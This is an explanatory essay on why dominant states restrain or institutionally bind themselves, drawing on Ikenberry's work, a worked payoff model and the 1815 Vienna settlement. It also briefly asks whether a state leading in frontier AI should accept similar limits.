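# Strategic restraint and institutional binding: why dominant states limit their own power, and whether a state leading in AI should

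## What does it mean for a dominant state to bind itself?

Strategic restraint is a very powerful state's choice not to use all its power, because its government expects to gain by holding back. Institutional binding goes further. A state binds itself by accepting rules or joining organisations that make acting alone difficult or damaging for any member, including the strongest. Both ideas come from the study of international relations, and the best-known account of them is by the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry. His *After Victory* (2000) examines what the winners of major wars did with their power in the settlements of 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. He found that from 1815 onwards the strongest winner relied more and more on institutions. The United States went furthest, after 1945, when it was in a position to dominate world politics without them.

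The leading state is the one with the largest share of power in a given order or technology. Scholars in this field often call it the "hegemon." When they write that a state fears or chooses something, they mean that the people who govern it do.

### Anarchy and the two fears

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states. States can still trade, conduct diplomacy and make law under anarchy, but nobody guarantees that they will keep their agreements. A shopkeeper whose supplier cheats him can go to court, and if he wins, bailiffs will collect the money. A government cheated by a great power can protest and can sometimes bring a case before an international court, but no higher authority will enforce the ruling.

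The lack of a guarantor matters most to weak states. An election or a coup can change a strong neighbour's intentions without changing its military strength, so a small country's government has to consider what the neighbour could do as well as what it says it will do. Ikenberry argues that the problem is sharpest just after a great war, when the winner has gained a "windfall" of power and the war has destroyed the old rules that might have limited its use.

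On his account, the winner can use its new power in one of three ways. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win one dispute after another over who gets what. It can abandon them, withdrawing from their disputes and going home. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that the other states accept as their own. To do this, it has to persuade them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

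Weak states have reason to fear abandonment as well as domination. A government that has cut its own army, or taken sides in a regional quarrel, because it counted on a powerful friend is worse off than before if the friend leaves. But a government that worries about abandonment will try to draw the strong state closer, which makes domination easier. Western Europe after 1945 is a good example. It feared that the United States would leave, and Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, recall the joke by Lord Ismay, NATO's first Secretary General, that the alliance existed to keep the "Russians out, the Germans down, and the Americans in".

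Governments that fear a strong state can arm themselves or ally with one another against it, which scholars call balancing. Neorealists, the school of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, regard balancing as the normal result of international anarchy. If they are right, other states should eventually balance against a dominant one. Ikenberry studies the cases where this did not happen.

### Three kinds of order

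An international order is the set of settled arrangements by which states deal with one another. Ikenberry distinguishes three kinds by how they distribute power and what limits it.

In a balance-of-power order, no state is strong enough to rule the others, and when one grows threatening, the others arm or ally against it. The Treaties of Utrecht in 1713 applied this principle by letting a grandson of Louis XIV keep the Spanish throne on condition that he gave up his claim to the French one, so that no one king would rule both countries. Such a system requires little trust between states and lets them change alliances, but it restrains a threatening state only as long as others are prepared to fight.

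In a hegemonic order, one state dominates the others through rewards and punishments. Athens in the fifth century BC began as the leader of a league of Greek cities against Persia. It collected their contributions, and when the island of Naxos tried to leave, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. The league had a common treasury and a council, but an order with joint bodies is still hegemonic if they cannot constrain the leader. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whose account Ikenberry takes as the standard one, argued that such an order reflects the distribution of power among states. When that distribution shifts, the order breaks down, usually in a great war, and a new leading state writes new rules.

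In a constitutional order, agreed rules limit what even the strongest state can do with its power. Ikenberry takes the idea from domestic politics. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it may not confiscate the losers' houses or cancel the next election, so the losers can accept defeat. In his phrase, such orders "limit the returns to power". The closest international example is the order that the United States and the other industrial democracies built after 1945, with its alliances, its economic institutions, and its regular opportunities for weaker members to influence American decisions, which the literature calls voice. Ikenberry does not claim that this order fully fits, because he treats the constitutional order as an ideal type that real settlements match to varying degrees.

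Roland (2003), reviewing the book, called the argument that victors pursue order by one of these three means "hardly original" and read it as a defence of institutionalism, the view that institutions have real influence over what states do. A state can also maintain more than one kind of order at once. In the same decades that the United States accepted joint rules with Western Europe, it coerced weaker governments in Latin America, so "the American order" differed by region. The distinction is still useful because hegemonic and constitutional orders can look alike from outside. Weak states may enjoy years of mild treatment under a hegemonic order, but under a constitutional one they have some reason to think it will continue.

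### Restraint, binding and sharing

People often confuse three things a strong state can do: leave its power unused, attach penalties to using it, and give something away. A hypothetical example helps to separate them.

Suppose a large, rich state, Norra, lies at the head of a river, and two small states, Velm and Osk, lie downstream. Norra has just finished a dam that can hold back the whole summer flow. Velm and Osk live off irrigated farms, and their armies together could not take the dam. Norra could now dominate them by demanding cheap grain every spring under threat of closing the gates. It could also abandon them by ending its flood warnings and its dredging of the lower channel.

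Norra lets the water through each summer and asks for nothing in return, because it wants a quiet border. This is strategic restraint. If the gates stayed open only because Norra's engineers could not close them, it would be incapacity, and Velm and Osk would not be reassured. The farmers downstream do well, but the arrangement depends only on the intentions of Norra's government, and the next minister can end it with a phone call without Norra losing anything.

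Now suppose that the three governments sign a treaty and set up a river commission. Engineers from all three countries work the gates together, and any change to the schedule needs two of the three members' votes. Norra deposits a large sum with a foreign bank, which Velm and Osk may claim if the gates close out of turn. Velm and Osk promise never to tax Norra's barges on the way to the sea. Norra has bound itself. Its army is as strong as before and it can still seize the dam, but it would have to publicly expel the foreign engineers, forfeit the deposit and lose its untaxed passage to the sea. The treaty penalizes one particular use of Norra's power. It also binds Velm and Osk, which is part of what Norra gains from it.

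A dominant state can share benefits without limiting its own power. Norra might give its neighbours a tenth of the dam's electricity for free, which would help them but leave its control of the gates unchanged. The gift could even leave them more exposed. If Velm closed its own power stations and relied on the free electricity, Norra could cut that off too. Such benefit-sharing differs from power-sharing, which gives others a say in decisions, as the votes on the commission do. Voice can also take a weaker form, in which Norra meets the downstream ministers every quarter, listens to them, and then decides alone.

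Each act can occur without the others. The commission could guarantee the flow of water while all the electricity stayed in Norra. The treaty could even let Norra take as much water as it does today and forbid only an increase, so that Norra would bind itself without giving up anything it currently does. So when a government announces that it is "sharing" or "showing restraint", it helps to ask what it could still do next year if it changed its mind, and what it would lose by doing so.

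Ikenberry uses these terms more loosely. He uses "strategic restraint" for all the methods by which states have limited power after wars, from separating and balancing in the early settlements to institutions in the later ones, so in his usage binding is one form of restraint. His historical claim still depends on the distinction, because he traces the growing use of binding from 1815 to 1945.

Binding can also go in only one direction. Deudney and Ikenberry use "co-binding" for states tying one another to institutions that constrain them all. They contrast it with the asymmetrical binding of a hegemony or an empire, as if Norra had written a river code that applied only to Velm and Osk. Their main example of co-binding is NATO. An ordinary alliance is a promise to fight on the same side, but NATO added joint planning of forces, an international military command and a standing political process,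 and its members worked to make leaving difficult. They also point to the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the heavy industries that countries needed to wage war. Real cases seldom fit the definition neatly. Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to bind the others while limiting its own freedom as little as it could, though he argues that it still ended up with limits on its power.

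No authority can compel a great power to stay in an organisation, so binding is always a matter of degree, and how strong it seems depends on how one thinks institutions work. On one view, which Ikenberry associates with the political scientist Robert Keohane, institutions are something like contracts, which states keep up because they supply information, make deals easier to reach and expose cheating. Ikenberry thinks institutions are "stickier" than this, because people arrange their affairs around them, which makes leaving harder even when the original reason for joining has gone. In the river case, after twenty years of reliable water, Velm's farmers have planted orchards, Norra's shipping firms have built wharves in Osk, and each country has companies that would suffer if the commission fell apart. The literature calls it lock-in when an order persists in this way after the balance of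 power behind it has changed. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* uses this binding quality to explain why the Western alliances kept their influence after the Soviet Union collapsed, when neorealists had expected that influence to decline.

### What "at the peak" means

It is puzzling when a state accepts limits at the peak of its power, while it still holds its advantage and nobody can force the concession. Defeated states accept limits on their armies, and declining empires negotiate their way out of colonies, because they have to. Norra would be signing the river treaty at its peak if it signed in the year it finished the dam. Fifteen years later, after Osk had found gas and Velm had built its own reservoirs, Norra might sign the same text, but it would be bargaining with neighbours who no longer depended on it.

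Ikenberry's central example is the United States between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions, NATO and the security treaty with Japan. The European great powers were exhausted, and in his judgement no state had ever come out of such a large war so dominant. He asks why a country in that position would agree to institutions that would limit its power.

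"Peak" here means the peak of a state's power relative to other states, so a country can pass its peak while still getting richer if others grow faster. Nobody can identify the peak with certainty until it is over, so for a government deciding what to do, "at the peak" can only mean "while we are clearly ahead".

Nobody can force the leading state to limit itself, but weaker states can still put pressure on it by stalling, arming, or seeking other allies. Ikenberry also asks why weaker states would settle early. If they expect the leading state to decline, they might do better to refuse its terms and wait for a better offer. Accepting early also risks domination by a state at its most dangerous. Explaining a settlement made at the peak of the leading state's power therefore means explaining why both sides would agree. In Ikenberry's explanation, the leading state accepts limits now in return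 for rules that it hopes will outlast its lead.

### Why the question now comes up about AI

A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at any given time. If these systems turn out to matter as much for industry, science and war as many governments expect, the state whose companies are ahead will be in something like Norra's position. Other governments will have similar fears that the leading state will use the systems against them, or keep the systems for itself and leave them behind. Some people have therefore proposed internationalisation, which would place the development or control of frontier AI under the joint authority of several states, and have urged the leading state to agree to it while it still leads. Others want the leading state to share the benefits but keep making the decisions itself. There are several reasons to doubt the comparison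 with the postwar settlements. No great war has cleared away the old rules, and most of the systems belong to private companies, which were not parties to the settlements at Utrecht or Vienna. The leading states in Ikenberry's account also had reason to expect their advantage to fade, whereas some people believe a lead in AI could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for a state to get what it wants against all others and keep that position.

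## Why would a state at the peak of its power accept limits?

A state that has just won a great war usually owes part of its lead to the damage done to other countries. In February 1948 George Kennan, who ran the planning staff of the US State Department, estimated that the United States had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3 percent of its people. He wanted relationships with other countries that would let the United States keep that position safely. Some of the gap would close anyway as factories in Europe and Japan restarted. Ikenberry, in *Democracy, Institutions, and American Restraint* (2002), uses Kennan's figures to show how lopsided the postwar world was. He argues that a state with such a lead can gain by accepting limits on its power, because they make its order easier to maintain and more likely to last.

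In the preface to the 2019 edition of *After Victory*, Ikenberry argues that an institution can prolong a powerful state's influence while limiting arbitrary use of that influence. This is his answer to two objections such a state could raise. The first is that institutions are not worth building if they cannot restrain anybody. The second is that if they can, the strongest state should stay out because it has the most freedom to lose. His example is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. He says it strengthens American economic influence and makes it last longer. The United States has the largest share of the votes there, but it has to work through a board on which other members also sit.

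### What domination costs

Maintaining dominance over other states carries continuing enforcement costs. Officials have to watch for evasion, bargain over each dispute, pay some governments to cooperate, threaten others, and occasionally carry out a threat to keep the rest credible. Ikenberry argues that over the long run a leader does better to shape what other governments want than to push them into each separate act. Governments that helped write the rules have less reason to evade them, and a dispute can go through an agreed procedure instead of becoming a trial of strength.

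American officials thought about the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for Europe's recovery, partly in this way. At a meeting in May 1947, Kennan said that the Europeans should acknowledge responsibility for the plan, because otherwise its opponents would put the whole burden on the United States and blame it for every failure. His colleague Charles Bohlen warned against seeming to force "the American way" on Europe. The State Department's first proposal for the postwar economy, a system of free trade, also appealed to officials because it would largely regulate itself and need little American management.

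The United States moved a long way from its original proposals to win the consent of the British and the continental Europeans, who feared a depression and wanted a more regulated economy. Binding also brings continuing burdens. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, points out that the American troops who occupied Germany and Japan never left, but became protectors. The records of 1947 show that officials expected consent to save them trouble, but not whether the United States spent less in total than it would have on a harsher order.

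Restraint has political as well as financial benefits. In the 2019 preface, Ikenberry calls it a neglected source of power, because a state that gets its way through agreed limits causes less anger than one that uses coercion. A leading state can draw on the resulting goodwill when it needs help with something the rules do not cover.

### Investing a temporary advantage

Enforcement costs would give a leader some reason for restraint even if it expected to remain dominant forever. Ikenberry's other reason depends on the leader expecting to decline. In his 2002 chapter he calls the creation of institutions a "hegemonic investment in the future", for which the leader gives up some of its present freedom.

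He says that this motive rests on two assumptions. The leading state must expect its power to decline, since otherwise it has no need to save for later. It must also believe that institutions have some force of their own. If they only reflect the distribution of power, the rules will change as soon as power shifts, and the leader will have limited itself for nothing.

Robert Keohane had argued that institutions sustain cooperation when hegemony fades. Ikenberry adds that they are just as important at the start of a state's dominance. If rules can outlast the dominance of the state that made them, a far-sighted government has a reason to write them while it is still strong enough to get them accepted.

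The winner of a war is unusually well placed to make this investment. It has more power than it immediately needs, and it can see that the surplus will shrink as other countries recover. Still, the decision is hard for its leaders, who have to admit to themselves that their country's position is temporary when it looks most permanent, and then persuade a legislature to give something up to benefit governments that will take office decades later.

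### Why weaker states would settle now

Ikenberry gives two reasons why weaker states would not hold out until the leader's decline brought them a better deal.

Waiting for a settlement hurts a poor country. Without one, power decides every dispute, and the weaker side loses more of them than it would under agreed rules. A government with ruined ports and a hungry population cannot easily accept losses today for a stronger bargaining position in fifteen years. The leading state can wait, which makes a trade possible in which the weaker states get good terms early and the leader gets a stable order later.

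The other reason is insurance. A weak state that cannot predict a strong one has to prepare for both domination and abandonment, by keeping a larger army than it would like or by courting other protectors. Ikenberry compares this spending to a "risk premium". If the leader can make itself predictable, the weaker state can spend the money on something else, and it also gains a say in the leader's decisions.

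The leader accepts limits at its peak in return for benefits it expects to receive during its decline. By then it is weaker, and the other states have less reason to keep their side of the bargain. Ikenberry acknowledges in the 2019 preface that weaker states may later be able to revise the bargain to fit the new distribution of power. That prospect makes it easier for them to sign, but every revision reduces the leader's later benefits. The rules therefore have to be flexible enough for weak states to accept them and rigid enough for the strong state to want them. In his theory, Ikenberry does not specify how much flexibility or rigidity is enough, and the answer probably differs from one institution to another.

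### A large gap in power, and democratic governments

Leading states have made this kind of bargain to very different degrees. Ikenberry attributes the variation to how unequal the states are after the war and whether they are democracies.

A large power gap makes it easier for both sides to agree on limits. A leader that is far ahead can give up short-term gains without endangering itself, and it has more to offer in exchange for other states' agreement. Weaker states have more to fear from a very strong neighbour, and so more reason to want its power limited. When states are nearly equal, the leader can concede little safely, and the others can protect themselves by ordinary balancing.

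But a larger power gap also raises what the leader could gain by dominating. Ikenberry's condition therefore mainly concerns whether a leader is able to bind itself, and leaves open whether it would want to. That depends on whether the leader expects to decline, which is the other part of his argument. Conditions most favour binding when the gap is very large now and the leader's own government expects it to close.

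Democracy matters because a promise of restraint is worth little unless others believe it. A very strong state has trouble making a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others have reason to think it will keep, because it can often break its word and get away with it. Ikenberry thinks democracies have several advantages in making such commitments. Many people take part in their decisions and an independent press reports on them, so foreign governments can see a change of policy coming. Opposition parties test how serious the government is. Where the constitution separates the powers of government, as the American one does, no single leader can easily make a sudden move against another state. An autocrat may reverse a policy overnight, and outsiders have little way of knowing that he is considering it.

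Foreigners can also work inside an open political system. European and Japanese governments have embassies, lobbyists and business partners in Washington who can press officials and members of Congress. Ikenberry uses the term "penetrated hegemony" for dominance that weaker states can influence in this way.

Ikenberry's evidence includes a trade dispute with Japan. From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to hold Japan to numerical targets for imports and threatened sanctions to help American car makers. Ikenberry reports that Japan largely resisted, with the help of protests from the European Union, even though its economy was in a slump and America's was growing. If a stronger power could simply turn its advantage into better terms, the United States should have done well. The new World Trade Organization then gave Japan a further defence, because its rules sent such disputes to arbitration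 and made unilateral sanctions illegal. The case fits Ikenberry's theory, but it is a mild test because Japan was one of the richest countries in the world, the dispute was about cars, and neither government was going to break the alliance over it.

The weaker states should be democracies as well, because the leader also relies on their promises. In Ikenberry's account, institutions are "stickier" between democracies than between other states, and a leader whose partners could quietly drop their commitments would be accepting limits in exchange for an order it might not get.

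This argument plays down the fact that elections can bring in a government that promised voters it would leave the institutions its predecessors joined. Ikenberry admits that the democratic process is messy and frustrating for diplomats, but he thinks democracies produce more consistent policies than autocracies over the long run. His case is strongest when a commitment is already so deep that leaving would hurt many voters.

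### How an order outlives the power behind it

Institutions get harder to leave as they age. Ikenberry explains this with increasing returns, an idea from economics. Each year of use makes an arrangement more valuable to its users and its competitors less attractive. The result is called path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones, even if people would choose differently if they could start again.

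The 2019 preface distinguishes two processes behind this. In the first, governments weigh the benefits and drawbacks of breaking away, and they have more to lose as trade, military planning and daily business with the other members grow. The second is political. Exporters, officials and military officers who depend on the institution form coalitions, within and across countries, that make it hard for a leader to pull out even when he wants to.

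Suppose that a trade organisation is worth 100 a year to a member, and a rival power offers to set up a new one worth 105. Switching would require new contracts, standards and supply routes, at a one-off cost of 80. The switch would take sixteen years to pay for itself, so the government that made it would bear the cost and a later one would get the gain. The rival also has to recruit members one at a time, and its organisation is worth little until many have joined. A challenger's order therefore has to be much better than the old one, or come after a shock, such as a great war, that has already destroyed the old arrangements.

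The same process binds the leading state. Its own companies and officials come to depend on the institutions it founded, which makes leaving harder. When it first signs, other governments can rely only on its word and the early penalties. Stronger protection comes later, as that dependence grows.

Ikenberry's main evidence that such orders last comes from the 1990s. He concedes in the 2019 preface that cooperation among Western states during the Cold War had too many explanations, since a common enemy would have kept them together anyway. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed that enemy, yet NATO and the American alliance with Japan survived, and in some areas cooperation grew.

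This tested whether the order depended on the Soviet threat, but it did not test the investment motive, because the United States was still getting stronger. Ikenberry himself reports that the American economy grew by 26 percent between 1990 and 1998, against 17 percent for Europe and 7 percent for Japan. The institutions had survived the end of the Soviet threat, but nobody could yet say whether they would survive the loss of America's advantage. Ikenberry also quotes a simpler explanation that fits the 1990s, from the political scientist William Wohlforth, who argued that the United States was so far ahead that no coalition could have balanced against it. Some scholars doubt that institutions bind great powers at all. Randall Schweller raises this doubt in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, though he otherwise praised the book.

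### A small model of the choice

The simple algebraic model below shows how the parts of the argument fit together. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and are not Ikenberry's.

A leading state chooses once, at its peak, between dominating and binding itself. While it is ahead, it gets H a year from dominating or a smaller amount, B, from binding itself. Between one year and the next there is a chance d that it loses its lead for good. If it dominated, it then gets only L a year, because other states now set the terms. If it bound itself, there is a chance q that the order survives its decline and it still gets B a year. Otherwise it gets L.

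The government values next year's payoffs somewhat less than this year's, by a discount factor δ. If δ = 0.95, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 95 now. A payoff of x every year, starting now and continuing forever, is worth x/(1 − δ).

Let V be the total value of a strategy to a state that is still ahead. It equals this year's payoff plus the discounted value of what may come next:

V(dominate) = H + δ[(1 − d) × V(dominate) + d × L/(1 − δ)]

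V(bind) = B + δ[(1 − d) × V(bind) + d × (qB + (1 − q)L)/(1 − δ)]

Moving the V terms to the left and dividing gives:

V(dominate) = [H + δdL/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − d)]

V(bind) = [B + δd(qB + (1 − q)L)/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − d)]

The denominators are the same, so the state does better by binding itself whenever the numerator for binding is larger. Subtracting δdL/(1 − δ) from both numerators and rearranging leaves the rule:

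**bind if H − B < δdq(B − L)/(1 − δ)**

A dominant state deciding whether to accept limits can compare what it gives up each year by holding back with the value of having a friendly order after its decline, multiplied by the chance that it declines and the chance that the order survives the decline.

If H = 10, B = 8, L = 3, q = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, binding lowers the leader's payoff by 2 a year. A surviving order gives a fallen leader 5 a year more than L, and those gains, discounted from next year on, total 95. With d = 0.05, the right side is 95 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 2.85, which is more than 2, so the leader should bind itself. With d = 0.01, the right side is only 0.57, so it should dominate. The two strategies are equally good at d = 2/57, or about 0.035.

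| Chance of decline each year | Average years in the lead | Value of dominating | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 177.6 | 153.6 |
| 3.5% | 29 | 144.1 | 144.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 131.8 | 140.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 108.3 | 133.8 |

With these numbers, a government should accept limits if it expects to lead for about twenty years, but not if it expects to lead for a century. The right side of the rule falls towards zero as the chance of decline does, and then only savings on enforcement could justify binding.

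Those savings are part of H, the profits of domination after paying for threats, bribes and garrisons. If resistance raised the cost of domination by 1 a year, H would fall to 9 and the threshold for d would halve, to about 1.75 percent. If H fell below B, the leader should bind itself no matter how long it expected to lead.

The result is also sensitive to q and δ. At d = 0.05, the order needs at least a 42 percent chance of surviving the leader's decline, so a government that doubts institutions as much as Schweller does would reject the bargain. Patience matters about as much, since lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces the right side from 2.85 to 1.35, and the leader should then dominate. This is a problem for Ikenberry's theory, because elected officials may make the most credible promises and also have the strongest reasons to think only as far as the next election.

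Among other simplifications, the weaker states in the model accept whatever the leader offers. In reality they may refuse, or they may sign but keep arming because they do not trust the promise, which would lower B. The leader in the model also chooses only once. A real government could sign the treaty, benefit from the cooperation, and break its word when doing so became advantageous. Other governments know this, which is why credible commitment matters so much to the theory.

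It also uses the same chance of decline for both strategies. If domination drove other states to form a coalition and raised the yearly chance of decline from 1 to 5 percent, while binding left it at 1 percent, domination would be worth 131.8 and binding 153.6. A leader that looked secure enough to dominate would then do better to hold back. But binding could also speed decline, because weaker states with open access to the leader's markets and technology might catch up faster. If binding raised the yearly chance to 5 percent and domination left it at 1 percent, domination would be worth 177.6 and binding 140.5.

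Finally, q is fixed in the model, whereas increasing returns imply that it should grow with the age of the order. An institution that is thirty years old when its founder declines has many more exporters and officials depending on it than one that is two years old. In the model, a higher chance of decline always strengthens the case for binding. If q rose over time, this would be true only up to a point, because a leader that expected to fall very soon would not have time to establish its institutions. A leader that foresaw its decline might be tempted to dominate for years and bind itself just before the end, but by then its institutions would be new and its neighbours would have less need of its promises.

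## Did the victors of 1815 bind themselves?

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia defeated Napoleon's France in 1814, and again in 1815 after he returned from exile. In between, their ministers met at the Congress of Vienna and redrew the map of Europe. The peace that followed was unusually long. Slantchev (2005) reports in *Territory and Commitment* that the great powers fought one another 20 times between 1715 and 1814, but only once in the era that followed, in the Crimean War of 1853–6. Historians use the name "Concert of Europe" for both that era and the great powers' practice of settling disputes and border changes together.

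Ikenberry begins his history of institutional binding with the 1815 settlement and treats Britain as the leading state, though he thinks there was less opportunity for binding than in 1945. If he is right, we should find that Britain bound itself to some degree and that its commitments affected what the powers did later.

### What Britain kept and what it gave back

Britain was the leading naval and financial power. Its navy had captured almost all the French, Dutch and Danish colonies, and its treasury paid other governments to keep armies in the field. On land, its ally Russia was a strong rival. In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers, Britain 255,000, Austria 220,000, France 132,000 and Prussia 130,000. Slantchev notes that the Russian army was less ready to fight than its size suggests, but he still regards Britain and Russia as the two dominant powers. In Ikenberry's theory a single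 leading state makes an offer to weaker ones, but in 1815 Britain could not impose limits on Russia, and any lasting order would need Russian restraint too.

Lord Castlereagh, the British Foreign Secretary, used money to hold the alliance together. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, the four allies agreed to stay allied for twenty years, and each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace with Napoleon. Britain also promised £5 million for that year, to be divided equally among the other three. An ally that settled privately with Napoleon would lose its subsidy. The treaty also bound Britain, which could no longer take the colonies it wanted and leave the others to fight on without it.

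Britain showed a different kind of restraint over colonies. In a treaty of August 1814, it returned the colonies that the Dutch had held at the start of 1803, including Java and the rest of the Dutch East Indies, except for the Cape of Good Hope and three settlements on the coast of Guiana. It also kept Ceylon, which the Dutch had given up in 1802. Under the May 1814 peace treaty with France, Britain gained Malta outright, and France recovered most of its colonies but lost Mauritius, Tobago and St Lucia.

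According to Slantchev, Castlereagh was willing to bargain away colonies that supplied raw materials but refused to give up those with naval bases. The Cape lay on the sea route to India, and Malta had a harbour in the middle of the Mediterranean. Returning colonies also helped Britain in Europe. Castlereagh wanted a large Dutch kingdom, including what is now Belgium, to block France in the north, and the British government set aside money for fortresses on the kingdom's border.

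Returning Java was therefore strategic restraint, because Britain gave up something it could have kept and expected to gain from a stronger Dutch neighbour across the Channel. But it did not bind Britain. The British navy could take the Dutch islands again in the next war, and Britain had set itself no penalty for doing so. Castlereagh also kept maritime rights off the agenda at Vienna. These covered what a navy at war could do to other countries' shipping, the area where Britain's power most worried its neighbours. In the river example, this would be like Norra giving its neighbours some land but refusing to discuss the dam.

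Some contemporaries thought Britain had wasted its victory. Friedrich von Gentz, secretary to the Congress, could not understand why a country that might have become the arbiter of Europe had given the Continent such weak help. Slantchev answers that Britain already had what it wanted. It did not seek land on the Continent and wanted only to prevent any one state from dominating it. Its ties to the Netherlands and Hanover gave it influence over the rivers that flowed into the North Sea between Dunkirk and Denmark.

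This account of British aims leaves out Ikenberry's investment motive. Britain had reasons to fear France and Russia in 1815 whether or not it expected its own lead to fade. The terms of the settlement alone do not show that Britain was investing for its decline. Showing that would require evidence that Castlereagh accepted limits because he expected Britain to weaken.

### France and the promise to meet

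The allies' first peace with France was mild. The second Peace of Paris, signed on 20 November 1815 after Napoleon's return, was harsher. It cut France back to its 1790 borders and imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs. France also had to pay for an occupying army of up to 150,000 men that could stay for up to five years. Even so, the terms left France a great power. The Duke of Wellington, who had commanded the British army at Waterloo, argued that if the allies took too much territory, France would wait for a good moment to win it back.

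Wellington's argument was not the only reason for leniency. Prussia tried to detach Alsace and Lorraine from France, and Russia tried to dictate to the new government in Paris. Slantchev thinks Castlereagh and the Austrian foreign minister, Prince Metternich, brought France back among the great powers because they feared a French partnership with Russia. He concludes that rivalry among the victors sped up France's return.

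On the same day as the peace treaty, the four victors signed the Quadruple Alliance. In Article III they renewed their military promises from Chaumont, which applied only against France and required each to send 60,000 men. In Article VI they agreed that the monarchs or their ministers would meet at fixed periods to discuss their common interests and consider measures for the peace and prosperity of Europe.

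Article VI had no equivalent in earlier peace treaties, but it committed its signatories to little. It created no permanent staff, voting procedure or method for settling disputes, and it set no penalty for staying away from meetings. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* calls the clause "little more than a pious exhortation". Breaking Article III would have had more serious consequences. If Britain had failed to send its 60,000 men, it would have abandoned its partners in a war and could hardly have counted on their armies afterwards. The article therefore bound Britain to the Continent, though only against one enemy.

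The powers first met at Aix-la-Chapelle in the autumn of 1818. They agreed to withdraw the occupying army two years before the limit and admitted France to their circle, an early case of binding a rival. They also renewed the Quadruple Alliance against France and told the French government in confidence. They were giving France a place in the system while still threatening to punish it if it left.

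### How far Britain would go

Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted a broader alliance that would protect Europe's borders and governments. The British delegation at Aix-la-Chapelle answered with a memorandum arguing that if one state broke the existing treaties, the others could resent it "if they shall think fit" but had no general duty to act. According to the memorandum, the whole group could not enforce the settlement without great inconvenience, so the treaty-makers had left enforcement to the states harmed by a violation.

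The disagreement widened in 1820, when army officers in Spain forced their king to accept a constitution and Alexander wanted the allies to respond together. Castlereagh set out the British position in his State Paper of May 1820. He argued that the alliance existed to free Europe from French military domination and to protect the territorial settlement, and that the allies had never meant it to supervise the internal affairs of other states. Britain would act when a real danger threatened Europe, but its government answered to Parliament and could not go to war for an abstract principle.

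In November 1820, after a revolution in Naples, Austria, Prussia and Russia issued the Troppau Protocol. It declared that a state whose government had changed through revolution, in a way that threatened its neighbours, would lose its place in the European alliance. The three powers would bring it back by peaceful means or, if necessary, by force. Britain had sent only an observer to Troppau, and Castlereagh publicly rejected the principle in January 1821. He objected to the claim that the alliance had a general right to intervene, but he did not object to Austria's suppressing the revolution in Naples, because he accepted that Austria had special interests in Italy.

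Castlereagh killed himself in August 1822, and George Canning, who had less interest in the congresses, replaced him. At the Congress of Verona that autumn, Wellington refused to support French intervention in Spain. France invaded anyway in April 1823, and Britain stayed out of the war. The historian M. S. Anderson, excerpted in Perlego's *Concert of Europe*, thinks Alexander's hopes for formal cooperation ended in the early 1820s but that the idea of a Concert continued to influence statesmen.

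The agreement to hold regular congresses did not bind Britain much, because Britain could withdraw seven years later and lose very little. It kept its navy, its bases and its influence over the Low Countries, and it could still attend a conference when it wanted to, as it did over Greece and Belgium.

The episode is awkward for Ikenberry's claim about democracies. In *Pushing Restraint*, Roberts (2001) calls "democracy" an odd word for Castlereagh's England, as Ikenberry acknowledges. Roberts adds that British parliamentary governments often exasperated European statesmen because they could not commit their successors. In 1820 Britain refused a wider commitment that the autocracies were eager to make. Ikenberry could reply that this supports him, since a government that must justify its promises to a legislature makes fewer of them and means them more. That reply is partly convincing for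 the promise against France. But it also implies that the most open of the great powers was the least willing to accept a general obligation, so openness alone cannot make a leading state bind itself.

### Four explanations of the peace

Even if Britain bound itself only slightly, the Concert could still have restrained the other powers. Scholars disagree about whether it did and, if so, how.

Ikenberry's explanation relies the most on institutions. In his account, the powers made a habit of consulting one another and kept potential rivals inside the alliance, where they could watch and influence them. Jennifer Mitzen makes the related argument in *Power in Concert* that when governments make a joint public promise in a forum, they expect one another to act consistently with it, and so feel less free to change course. She does not claim that this always works. If either account is right,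 governments should have behaved differently than they would have without the treaties and meetings.

The historian Paul Schroeder rejects the usual view that a balance of power kept the peace after 1815, because no coalition of central European states could have stopped Britain and Russia if the two had acted together. In his account, two decades of war taught statesmen that seizing and trading territory was ruinous. They came to share a new understanding of rules and rights, under which the strongest powers left the others room to act.

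Slantchev objects that this describes the new behaviour without explaining where it came from. The powers went back to war once the Concert collapsed, and they had never stopped using force outside Europe. If a change in attitudes caused the peace, one has to explain why attitudes changed back. He assumes that governments wanted much the same things as before and looks for changes in their circumstances.

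He calls the settlement a self-enforcing equilibrium, an arrangement that nobody gains by breaking, given how the others will respond. It needs no authority to enforce it as long as each state either likes what it has or expects to lose by trying to get more. In 1815 governments valued territory above almost everything, because it gave them taxes, soldiers and defensible borders. By drawing the map carefully, the victors could give each state a reason to keep to the settlement.

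The victors satisfied the strongest powers by granting most of their demands. Russia took the largest share of the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state that Napoleon had created, and Britain got its bases and a friendly state in the Low Countries. They surrounded France with states that had the motive and the means to resist it, including the new Dutch kingdom in the north, Prussia on the Rhine, a neutral Switzerland, and a stronger Sardinia, with Austria behind it in Italy. They also largely kept Napoleon's mergers of the small German states, leaving 38 where there had once been more than 350. In the eighteenth century the weakness of the many small states had tempted their neighbours, and the scattered lands of Austria and Prussia had been hard to defend. Under the old practice of compensation, when one power gained territory its rivals expected to gain as much, so each seizure led to another.

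If Slantchev is right, the order of 1815 needed no binding, and Article VI was only a convenience. On his account, Britain kept the settlement because it had no use for land in Europe, and Russia kept it because it had already gained what it wanted.

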